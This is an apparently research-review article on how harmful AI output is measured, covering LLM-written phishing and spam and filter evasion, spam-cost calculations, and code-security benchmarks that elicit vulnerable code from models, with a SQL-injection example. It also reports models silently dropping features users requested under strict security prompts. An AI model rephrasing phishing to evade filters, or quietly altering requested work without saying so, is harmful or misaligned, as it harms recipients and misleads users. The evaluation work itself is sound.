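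Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) generated about 300 phishing emails with GPT-4o and Llama 3 for *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They inspected the emails by hand for realism and for whether they followed instructions, and kept 88 (about 29%), 43 from GPT-4o and 45 from Llama 3. They attribute the shortfall to safeguards that made the models less likely to write realistic phishing emails.

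Safeguards might explain this result, but so might weak writing or unsuitable instructions. The team asked for 15 different emails at a time, which may have lowered their quality. They did not rate genuine phishing emails by the same standard, and many of those might have failed too. The 29% is therefore better evidence that compliance and quality differ than that safeguards work. If the rejected emails were recognisable attempts, they would count as failures of the model under HarmBench's rule but as harmless under a test of quality.

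### Whether a filter would stop it

Kulal and colleagues then ran 30 versions of their own phishing detectors on the 88 emails, and the versions caught between 47% and 100% of them. All 88 were phishing, so a detector that flagged every email would also have caught 100%. On a mixed set of older mail, the team's best detector had an accuracy of 94.26% and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.39%. These figures imply that it flagged about 5.5% of legitimate emails.

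The legitimate emails came from employees of the energy company Enron between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing emails dated from 2005 to 2024. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising office mail from around 2000. Brand-name phishing from GPT-4o looks nothing like that mail, so the detector could easily flag it even without having learned to recognise deception.

Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, trained detectors on real mail and tested them on mail that language models had written. The accuracy of one of them, ModernBERT, fell from 99.2% to 87.3%. A natural reading is that model-written phishing gets past filters more easily. For some of the smaller detectors, however, the study also reports precision and recall, which suggest something else:

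| Detector, trained on real mail | Precision on real mail | Recall on real mail | Precision on model-written mail | Recall on model-written mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 86.9% | 84.4% | 71.8% | 96.5% |
| BiLSTM | 89.8% | 89.3% | 67.9% | 97.4% |
| BiLSTM with multi-head attention | 93.1% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| The same, trained to imitate a larger model | 97.5% | 97.2% | 82.3% | 98.3% |

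Recall went up in every row, so these detectors caught a larger share of the model-written phishing than of the real phishing. Precision fell because they flagged more legitimate emails. The model-written collection included legitimate mail too, and the detectors apparently flagged much of it. For a company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot, the greater risk from such a filter may be lost business mail. The study doesn't include enough detail to show whether ModernBERT failed in the same way.

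Training on both kinds of mail brought ModernBERT's accuracy back to 99.0% on a mixture of the two. When trained only on model-written mail, the simplest detector caught just 45% of real phishing. A message's pass rate therefore depends on the filter's training data, so a tester who reports the rate has to say how the filter was trained.

Rephrasing tests ask whether a model can make an existing message harder to catch. Hasan and colleagues ran the 189 rephrased emails through three language models that acted as detectors. All three had previously recognised the originals as phishing. In a separate test, the team measured how often the same detectors flagged safe emails in English:

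| Detector | Rephrased phishing missed | Safe English emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% |

Grok-3 has the best result in the middle column because it missed nothing, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of safe emails. Claude missed the most and raised the fewest false alarms. The ranking may therefore reflect how readily each detector flags an email more than how well it handles rephrasing.

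Other studies have found larger effects on conventional filters. Kulal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Utaliyeva and colleagues in which spam detection fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. Toth and colleagues cite Afane and colleagues, who found in 2024 that rephrasing substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint. These results are more relevant to real inboxes than tests of experimental detectors are, but companies update their filters, so the weaknesses found in 2024 may since have been fixed.

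### Why spam is hard to label

Toth and colleagues built the PhishFuzzer dataset to test detectors on phishing, spam and valid emails. They began with 3,300 real emails and had a language model write six variants of each, in three lengths and with either well-known or invented organisations. Every variant kept the label of its original. In a revised version of the study, they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B on all 23,100 emails, once with only the subject and body and once with the sender, links and attachment names as well.

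It scores each class by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Gemini, text only | Gemini, all details | Qwen, text only | Qwen, all details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for phishing | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.893 | 0.917 |
| F1 for spam | 0.428 | 0.383 | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| Recall for spam | 28.7% | 24.7% | 25.1% | 19.1% |

Both models were good at finding phishing and poor at finding spam. On text alone, Gemini's precision for spam was about 85% (calculated from its F1 and recall), but it identified fewer than three in ten spam emails. It called 4,930 spam emails valid, roughly two thirds of the spam in the dataset.

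Including the sender's address and links made spam detection worse, probably in part because of how Toth and colleagues built the dataset. Their instructions allowed only invented or look-alike web addresses in phishing variants, but let spam use companies' real addresses, as genuine marketing does. The extra details therefore made phishing easier to recognise and made spam look more like ordinary mail. The same design may have exaggerated the improvement on phishing.

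For 467 of the 3,300 originals, Gemini, given only the text, gave the wrong label to all seven versions. Random mistakes would rarely affect all seven, so the model is consistently applying a different standard from the person who labelled the email. Sometimes the model is right. Toth and colleagues investigated one email labelled "phishing" in an older public collection and found that it was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

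Whether a message is spam may have no right answer. Toth and colleagues note that the relevance of a promotion or conference invitation depends on the recipient's preferences, so one researcher could welcome an invitation that another considers spam. A language model that sees only the target model's reply is therefore a poor judge of whether that reply is spam. A judge like Gemini would probably pass most spam as ordinary mail, which would make the target model look safer than it is. A tester can avoid much of this problem by stating in the request that the recipients have not consented and giving the judge both the request and the reply.

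### What a message costs

Eskandarian and colleagues describe an experiment by Hazell in 2023, who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write more than 600 personalised phishing emails addressed to British members of parliament, at less than a cent each. Providers charge by the token, so anyone can repeat the calculation for another model:

cost per message = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

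Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A 500-token request that produces a 300-token email then costs $0.001 + $0.003, or 0.4 cents. With a model at a tenth of the price, the email would cost 0.04 cents. At the original prices, a model that first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, which providers generally charge for as output, would raise the cost to 3.4 cents.

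Checking the emails can cost much more than generating them. If a person paid $15 an hour spends 30 seconds on each, inspection costs 12.5 cents per email. At the rate Kulal and colleagues found, about one in 3.4 emails is usable, so each usable email costs about 43 cents to inspect but only 1.4 cents to generate. A lower token price would therefore hardly change the total cost.

The cost per recipient also depends on whether everybody gets the same text. A copywriter who charges $50 for an advertisement sent to a million people costs the sender 0.005 cents per recipient, far less than a separate model-written email for each. The model saves money when every recipient gets a different message. At the assumed prices, generating a million separate emails costs $4,000, while paying a person the same hourly wage to spend five minutes on each would cost $1.25 million. A cost per message means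 little unless the tester also reports how many people receive each text.

### One model on four measures

A hypothetical model receives 1,000 requests for spam and refuses 900. Of its 100 attempts, 29 are realistic, the same share as in the study by Kulal and colleagues. A filter stops 90% of those, so about three get through. At the prices above, the sender pays at most $4 for the requests and $12.50 to have someone inspect the attempts, a total of about $5.70 for each message that gets through.

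| Measure | Result | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 90% | Safe |
| Realistic messages | 29 per 1,000 requests | Fairly safe |
| Realistic messages that pass the filter | About 3 per 1,000 requests | Safe |
| Cost of each message that passes | About $5.70 | Unsafe if many people can receive the same text |

The high refusal rate offers almost no protection against a sender who can get one good advertisement for $5.70 and send it to a million people. It is a serious obstacle for a sender who wants a million different messages, because they would need about 345 million requests and would pay about $5.7 million. The calculation assumes that the filter checks only the wording. A real filter may also detect a million identical copies, and the model's provider would probably notice 345 million requests.

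## Code security measured on fixed programming tasks

Code is easier to check than spam because a tester can run a program and see what it does. Testers usually give every model the same ordinary programming tasks. For each task, they choose in advance a vulnerability that programmers often introduce in that kind of code, usually identified by its CWE number. The request doesn't mention security, and the tester checks whether the finished program contains the vulnerability. Because the tasks stay the same, testers can compare models and track them over time, which is hard to do when searching for prompts that make one model produce a chosen vulnerability.

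### One task, two answers

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that looks up a customer by name in a database. A model might write this:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Or it might write this:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
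    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Both versions return the right record for "Alice". The version with the plus signs pastes the name into the database command, so a quotation mark in the name ends the quoted text early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. An attacker can use this flaw, called SQL injection (CWE-89), to add a condition that is true for every customer and get the whole table. The version with the question mark sends the name separately, so the database only compares it with stored names. An honest user might never notice the difference, unless a name like O'Brien causes an error.

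In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. They had it complete unfinished C and Python programs based on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable, according to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026). Researchers still cite this figure, but Copilot then ran on a model from the GPT-3 generation. Mistakes were also easy to make in these tasks, so the figure does not estimate how much of Copilot's everyday code was vulnerable.

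### What static analysis misses

Many early tests used static analysis tools such as GitHub's CodeQL. These tools look for patterns known to be insecure, like user input that reaches a database command unchanged, so they can only find mistakes that match their rules.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the team behind the SecurityEval test set. On the same Copilot programs, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46%, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. If the manual labels were right and CodeQL raised no false alarms, its recall was 25%. The detector in CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta, had a recall of 79% against manual labels, so it missed about one in five vulnerable programs.

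*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how such misses happen. In one task, a program has to check that a web address belongs to a trusted site before redirecting a user there. CodeQL's rule looks for a few common mistakes in this check. It caught two insecure programs but missed two others that differed only slightly, and it wrongly flagged a secure one.

Morkonda and colleagues tested seven coding tools on 81 Python tasks aimed at 12 weaknesses. The static analyser CodeQL found no instances of six of the weaknesses, and it had no rule for three of those six. The team then used GPT-4o to look for these weaknesses, but its results are also uncertain. A zero in a static analysis report can therefore mean that the code is clean, that the analyser's rules missed the weakness, or that it had no rule for it.

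Incomplete code is another problem. CyberSecEval includes vulnerable samples from public projects, but when Peng and colleagues reran the benchmark's own analyser on the 1,916 samples, it flagged only 562 again. Many were fragments with syntax errors or missing parts.

### Why the program also has to work

If testers score only security, a model can do well by writing useless code, because a function that does nothing has no SQL injection vulnerability. A training method can also appear to improve security when it has only taught the model to avoid risky operations.

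Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) found that most studies of methods for secure code generation measure security and function on different tasks. The functional tests are typically algorithm puzzles, which rarely involve files, passwords or databases. A model could therefore score well on both tests while failing to write a working login page.

Peng and colleagues found a similar result with SafeCoder, a method of fine-tuning models to write secure code. On separate tests of security and function, SafeCoder had made the code of CodeLlama 7B, an older open model, much more secure without reducing the model's ability to write working programs. When Peng and colleagues tested both on the same programs, SafeCoder reduced the share that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%. The share that both worked and passed the security tests fell by nearly half, from 13.8% to 7.4%.

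### Running the code against attacks

CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model gets a description of a function, its inputs and outputs, and often some examples. Peng and colleagues kept the tasks simple so that most models could write working code, and removed hints about security, including variable names containing "safe" or "unsafe".

A dynamic test then runs each program on ordinary inputs and on hostile ones. For the customer lookup, an ordinary test would look up "Alice" and pass if the program returned one record, while an attack test would send a hostile name and pass if it returned none. Other weaknesses need different checks. CWEval sets a time limit to test whether an attacker could tie up the program, and for memory errors in C it uses a tool that reports when the program reads or writes outside its own memory.

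Each task also comes with a secure solution and at least one insecure solution that works. Running both confirms that the attack succeeds on the insecure version and that a programmer can prevent it without breaking the function.

*BaxBench* (2025), by Vero and colleagues, applies the same idea to whole backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests. The 11 models in that experiment date from early 2025 or before.

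A failed attack is much weaker evidence of security than the strong evidence a successful attack gives of a vulnerability. Livshits points out that "not found" often only means "not reached", since real flaws can depend on rare combinations of conditions. CWEval tests each program only for the weakness its task targets. A program that passes has withstood a few planned attacks but could still have another flaw, so the true share of vulnerable programs is probably higher than the measured one.

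### Two ways to express the result

The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and pass the security tests. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security tests:

gap = (working programs − working and secure programs) / all programs

conditional vulnerability rate = (working programs − working and secure programs) / working programs

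Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 800 work and 600 both work and pass the security tests. The gap between the two rates is 80% − 60%, or 20 percentage points, which is the share of all the programs that work but fail the security tests. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail those tests, here 200/800, or 25%. This rate is more useful to a programmer who has discarded the broken programs and wants to know how far to trust the rest.

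A smaller gap can simply mean that a model writes fewer working programs. SafeCoder reduced CodeLlama's gap from 17.0 to 8.0 points, but the model became much less useful and its conditional vulnerability rate hardly changed, falling from 55% to 52%.

Researchers also vary the number of attempts, k. With k = 1, they measure how often a single program works or is secure. With k = 50, they estimate how often at least one of 50 programs does. If n programs were generated for a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

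1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If 10 of 100 programs work and are secure, the result is 10% for k = 1 and 99.9% for k = 50. A result at k = 50 shows whether the model can write secure code at all. It is little comfort to a user who asks for one program, or who gets 50 and can't tell which of them are safe.

### Thirty-two models over three generations

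In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published a study of 32 models from seven families, two with private parameters (OpenAI and Google) and five with published parameters (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). For each family, the team chose three successive versions of the flagship model and any smaller, cheaper model from the same stages. They used 100 programs per model for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, 380,800 in all, and did not ask the models for secure code.

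At k = 1, the newest flagship in every family wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the first flagship did, but the gap for the newest flagships still ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Family | First and newest flagship | Change in gap, k = 1 | Change in gap, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 points | −14.8 points |
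| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | No significant change |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

The table doesn't show which company is improving fastest. OpenAI's first and newest models are more than two years apart, while MiniMax's are less than six months apart.

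Google's models improved a great deal at k = 1. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from 38% to about 66%. Google appears to have made the least progress when measured by the difference between these shares, which hardly changed because both rose by almost the same amount. The conditional vulnerability rate calculated from these figures, which is the share of working programs that were insecure, fell from 45% to 30%.

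Progress was also uneven. OpenAI's gap fell to about 10 points with GPT-5, then widened slightly with GPT-5.6 Sol. At k = 50, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened with the middle version, then narrowed. Qwen's middle flagship, Qwen 3 Coder, was built specifically for programming, yet it had the worst security record of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 most troublesome weaknesses.

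Smaller models were often no worse than their flagships. Across 11 pairs of models, each compared at two values of k, 13 of the 22 comparisons showed no significant difference. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at k = 1 was 4.8 points narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the 5% threshold, about one of 22 comparisons would be significant by chance, so this single exception is weak evidence of a real difference.

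DeepSeek V4 Flash is more worrying. It wrote working programs almost as often as the larger V4 Pro, but its gap was 5.9 points wider at k = 1. A developer who compared the two only on whether their code ran would see little reason to pay for the larger model.

The 380,800 programs give precise estimates for these 119 tasks, but programs written for the same task are not independent tests of security, so the team grouped results by task in its statistical analysis. CWEval and its secure solutions are public, so newer models may have trained on them, and some of the improvement could be memorisation.

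### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

Two weaknesses remained in nearly all the working programs from almost every model. In log injection (CWE-117), a program writes a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks, so the visitor can forge a log entry. In HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), a web server puts a visitor's text into the header of its reply without removing line breaks, so an attacker can control the rest of the reply. Removing the line breaks prevents both. GPT-5 removed them in more than half of its working programs for CWE-113, which suggests that the other models had not learned when the precaution was needed, not that it was too difficult for them.

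Other weaknesses changed in different ways:

| Weakness | Change from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker chooses where the server connects | Less common in every family |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker's script reaches a web page | Gone in OpenAI's newest flagship; still in all of Qwen's working programs |
| Path traversal (CWE-22), in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder | Much less common in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's flagships; still in at least half of the working programs from every other newest model |
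| Faulty signature checks (CWE-347) | Less common in OpenAI's and Google's models; no comparable gain among the open-weight families |
| Uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400) | More common in the flagships of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek |
| Reading outside a block of memory (CWE-125) | Absent from OpenAI's first models; present in its newest |

CWE-400 increased because the newest flagship models wrote programs that treated a user's search text as a regular expression, a pattern that allows more flexible searches. Older models' programs searched for the text literally. The added flexibility made the newer programs less secure, because an attacker can write a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match.

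The rate of the same weakness also varied greatly between languages. Among working programs that check a signature, 73% were vulnerable in Go and 4% in Python. The Python library rejects a signature unless the programmer names the method used to create it, which prevents the mistake. For unsafe loading of data (CWE-502), the rate was 80% in Python and zero in JavaScript. The Python task imports an unsafe loader, which most models used, while the JavaScript loader is safe by default.

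The 80% rate is therefore partly a result of the code the task gave the model. That code is realistic, since old projects contain many unsafe functions, but the rate could have been very different if the task had imported something else. Several weaknesses also have only one or two tasks, so these results are better evidence about particular programs than about CWE types in general.

### Smarter, but not safer?

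In *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026), Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval. They generated 10 programs per task and mainly reported results for k = 10.

| Family | First and last version | Change in gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 | −21.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5, 4.5 | −12.9 | 17.7 |
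| Llama | 3, 4 Scout | −1.9 (not significant) | 25.2 |

Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in the GPT and Claude models marginal and put it at about 5 points, which is roughly the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o or from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7. But the GPT gap fell by about two thirds over all four versions, which is hard to call marginal, and the paper's title fits the Llama models much better than the GPT models.

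They also concluded that commercial models were improving while open-weight ones stagnated. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five open-weight families and found progress in all of them. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the earlier study having tested Llama as its only open-weight family. Both studies found that log injection and response splitting persist and that memory errors have returned. In the earlier study, every working program that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the CWE-125 test was vulnerable.

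Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, reports a more pessimistic trend. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers more than 150 models and reports secure code in 55% of tasks, with little change over time. The company's later report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), gives an average of 56%. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, while more than half the models scored between 50% and 53%. Models specialised for coding did no better than general ones.

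Veracode's figures come from static analysis, so the rate of secure code depends on the scanner's rules and doesn't measure whether the programs worked. An average over many models also changes slowly as new ones are added. If 140 older models average 54% and 10 new ones average 70%, the overall average is only 55.1%. The figures are good evidence that insecure code remains common, but the tests that follow successive versions of the same model families are better evidence about progress.

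### Vague requests

Benchmark tasks are usually much clearer than the requests people type. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 Python tasks in four versions, ranging from a precise specification an experienced engineer might write to a beginner's request with missing details and contradictions. They gave these tasks, none of which mentioned security, to ten models and measured the share of working programs that were vulnerable.

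| Type of weakness | Clearest request | Fairly clear | Vague | Vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (CWE-284) | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions (CWE-703) | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Making input safe, including against injection (CWE-707) | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Calculation (CWE-682) | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that vaguer requests consistently lead to less secure code. Their figures support this for access control and error handling, but not for injection or calculation errors. A plausible reason is that access control depends on the situation, so the model has to guess who may see a record if the request doesn't specify it. Preventing injection doesn't require such a guess, because the safe way to put a name into a database command is the same for every customer list.

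The detector automatically reviewed the code against a checklist for each weakness, but didn't attack the running program. It may have counted some reasonable guesses as flaws. Because the vaguest requests also contain contradictions, the last column doesn't isolate the effect of missing detail.

### Asking for secure code

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to write secure code. Peng and colleagues added one sentence that asked for secure code without vulnerabilities, and measured the effect on four models from 2024:

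| Model | Programs that work, without and with the reminder | Programs that work and are secure | Working programs that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4%, 75.2% | 44.5%, 48.2% | 41%, 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8%, 71.6% | 43.2%, 47.1% | 41%, 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7%, 68.2% | 35.3%, 36.2% | 50%, 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8%, 65.8% | 39.6%, 36.9% | 45%, 44% |

With the reminder, the last column, calculated from the other two, improves for every model. But Llama wrote so many more broken programs that it produced fewer secure working ones than without the reminder. The reminder helped the other three models only a little, and at least a third of their working programs were still vulnerable.

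Naming specific risks in a prompt prevents more vulnerable code than a general reminder to write securely. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on ambiguous requests and other situations that often lead to insecure code. Of the programs written for the ambiguous requests, 66% were vulnerable, even though the published example of such a request already asks for secure code. When the team added specific guidance, such as a list of common risks in the programming language, average vulnerability rates fell by 37% to 45%, depending on the model.

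The guidance sometimes seemed to make code worse. When the user wanted something that conflicts with good security practice, up to 19% of outputs changed from secure to vulnerable. Chance could explain much of this, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1. About 52% of outputs in this group were vulnerable without the guidance. If the guidance had no effect and every answer were an independent draw at that rate, about 25% of pairs of answers (0.48 × 0.52) would go from secure to vulnerable, and as many would go the other way. The net improvement of 12 points is therefore more informative than the 19%.

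A security reminder can also change what the program does. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B 424 risky Python tasks with different instructions. Under stricter prompts, the models sometimes removed or rewrote an unsafe feature the user had explicitly requested, without saying so. A static analyser would count this as an improvement, even though the program would not do what the user asked.

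For GPT-4o, stronger instructions reduced serious findings from 20.8% to 13.6%, while minor ones rose from 32% to 43.5%. A simple count of findings would miss this shift towards less serious problems. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o failed to return valid code for 338 of the 424 tasks, compared with 37 to 52 under the more structured prompts. A comparison with the plainest prompt would therefore set the 86 tasks for which it returned valid code against nearly the whole set.

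### Coding agents in whole repositories

Programmers increasingly give a model access to an entire project and ask for a new feature. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run the program and try again. It has more chances to find an existing safety function, but also far more code to understand. CWEval's solutions are about 10 lines long, so testing them provides little evidence about this kind of work.

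Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from real security mistakes in open-source Python projects. They made each task as follows:

1. Find a change in which developers repaired a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. Go back to the version just before the repair, which works but is vulnerable.
3. Remove the feature that contained the vulnerability.
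4. Have a language model write a request for the missing feature, without mentioning the security problem.
5. Give an agent the project and the request, then run the functional tests and the security tests on its solution.

They kept a task only if the tests behaved as expected on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both the functional and security tests, the vulnerable version had to pass only the functional tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. People also checked the security tests and rewrote any that would have rejected a safe solution because it differed from the developers' own.

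SusVibes has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. Of the 12 combinations of agent software and model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet most often produced working code. It solved 57% of the tasks, but its code both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8% of all tasks, a gap of 45.2 points. The conditional vulnerability rate, meaning the share of working solutions that failed the security tests, is 79.3%.

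For comparison, the gap for Claude 4 Sonnet on CWEval is about 25 points, based on figures from Cannavale and colleagues. The comparison is rough because they allowed ten attempts per task, but it fits the idea that secure code is harder to write inside a large project. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, and newer models may do better.

The rate is also high because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that people had originally written insecurely. The conditional vulnerability rate for the original human code is therefore 100% by construction. The agent avoided the human mistake in about one working solution in five. The 79.3% is evidence that agents often make the same mistakes as people, but it isn't an estimate of how much agent-written code is vulnerable in general, and it doesn't show that agents write worse code than human programmers.

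Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of hint. In one, the agent first had to identify the likely weaknesses. In the other, they told it which CWE type the task targeted, which a real user would rarely know. Security improved, but the share of working solutions fell by about 7 percentage points, apparently because the agents had trouble adding protections without breaking features.

Asking the model how sure it is won't reliably identify the vulnerable programs either. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) compared three models' confidence in their code with the results of functional and attack tests. The models were generally overconfident, and their confidence was less reliable for whole repositories than for self-contained programs. Using the confidence scores to choose programs for automatic repair fixed few vulnerabilities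 and often broke working code.

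## Tests that aim at a chosen vulnerability

In a test like CWEval, the tester chooses a set of programming tasks and measures how many of the answers are insecure. A tester can also choose a weakness first, such as SQL injection, and then search for requests that lead a model to produce it. This search can find failures that a small set of tasks would miss. The result also means something different, because the tester keeps the requests on which a model fails and discards many of the others.

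### From vulnerable code back to a request

Hajipour, Hassler and colleagues (2023) automated this search in *CodeLMSec Benchmark*. A code model turns the opening of a program into a complete program. They wanted to go the other way, from a flawed program to an opening that might have led to it, and they used the target model itself to do so:

1. Choose a weakness and collect four short programs that contain it. Split each one into a harmless opening (imports, a function name and a comment describing the task) and the remainder, which contains the flaw.
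2. Show the model three of the programs in reverse order, with the flawed part before the opening, then show it the flawed part of the fourth. The model continues the pattern by writing a new opening.
3. Give each new opening to the model as an ordinary request and let it complete the program.
4. Run the static analyser CodeQL on the result and record which weaknesses it finds.

The team did this for 13 CWE types with ChatGPT and CodeGen 6B, an open code model. CodeQL flagged 501 of the Python programs that ChatGPT wrote from the new openings, compared with 47 from the same number of attempts using only the original openings. For CodeGen, the figures were 124 and 59. CodeGen produced 15 log injection flaws (CWE-117) from the new openings and none from the original ones. A tester who relied on a few handwritten examples could have concluded that CodeGen didn't make this mistake.

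The number of flagged programs also depends on how many attempts the search makes. When the team raised the number of attempts to 1,125 per weakness, the counts for some weaknesses, such as writing outside a block of memory in C, grew almost in proportion, while others levelled off. Counts should therefore be reported with the number of attempts.

### What the count means

To compare models, the team built a fixed set of 280 openings, 200 for Python and 80 for C. For each weakness in each language, GPT-4 and Code Llama 34B wrote 50 openings, and the team kept 20. It treated an opening from GPT-4 as promising if GPT-4 then wrote at least one vulnerable program in five attempts. Five other models completed each opening five times, producing 1,000 Python programs per model. The results by weakness come from the *CodeLMSec Benchmark* web page of CISPA, the research centre where the team works.

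| Model | Python programs flagged, out of 1,000 | Flagged for one of the ten chosen weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 544 | 520 |
| ChatGPT | 567 | 486 |
| Code Llama 13B | 588 | 509 |
| StarCoder 7B | 622 | 492 |
| WizardCoder 15B | 747 | 424 |

The last column adds up the counts for the ten weaknesses and almost reverses the ranking. WizardCoder looks worst overall because CodeQL found 323 flaws of other types in its programs, but it has the fewest of the flaws the openings were meant to produce. A test aimed at a chosen vulnerability should report that vulnerability separately, since the total also includes any other flaws the analyser finds.

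The 54% in the first row is the share of vulnerable code CodeGen wrote for Python openings selected because they had led to flaws, not the share across all its Python code. If a model writes insecure code for 20 of 1,000 ordinary requests, always the same 20, its failure rate is 2%, but a benchmark made of only those 20 will measure 100%. CodeLMSec's filter is less strict, because it requires only one flaw in five attempts, and an opening that leads to a flaw 10% of the time has a 41% chance of meeting that requirement. The filter still raises the measured rate, by an amount that can't be determined from the data.

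A model can also look worse on openings found by searching that same model. The team exchanged the openings that had produced at least one vulnerable program, with these results:

| Model that completed the openings | Openings found with CodeGen | Openings found with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python | 30% vulnerable | 34% vulnerable |
| ChatGPT, Python | 40% | 81% |
| CodeGen, C | 55% | 52% |
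| ChatGPT, C | 49% | 88% |

ChatGPT's rate for Python is twice as high on its own openings as on CodeGen's, while CodeGen does about equally badly on both. The openings work on other models, so a shared set is useful for comparing models. However, the comparison is fair only if none of the models helped to choose the openings.

The count also doesn't show whether the programs work, a limitation that Santos de Moura and colleagues find in early static benchmarks generally. Hajipour and colleagues note that CodeGen has slightly fewer flagged programs than ChatGPT but solves only 29% of a standard set of programming exercises, compared with 73% for ChatGPT. CodeGen may appear safer partly because some of its code does too little to be dangerous.

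Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, ran the benchmark on newer models and found vulnerable code in 22% of answers from Qwen3-32B, 36% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 42% from DeepSeek-R1. The five models from 2023 had produced it in 52% to 73% of their first answers, counting both languages together. The drop probably reflects real progress, but Liu and colleagues gave every model general safety instructions, which the earlier test did not.

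Newer searches also start from a named weakness. *SecureForge* (2026) has a model write realistic coding tasks from MITRE's description of a CWE type, then removes any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities. It also adds wording a careful programmer might use, such as a request to sanitise input properly. The method keeps the tasks for which the target's code still fails static analysis. These failures are harder to excuse than failures on a bare request, because the user asked for some care.

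### Vulnerable code as training material

Developers can use the failures from a targeted search to train a safer model. Liu and colleagues did this with their training method, PurpCode. They first gathered Python code with known flaws and kept only samples in which an analyser, mainly Amazon's CodeGuru, confirmed a vulnerability.

| Source | Samples collected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software | 8,005 | 1,934 (24.2%) |
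| Earlier research datasets, mostly translated from other languages | 64,685 | 2,869 (4.4%) |
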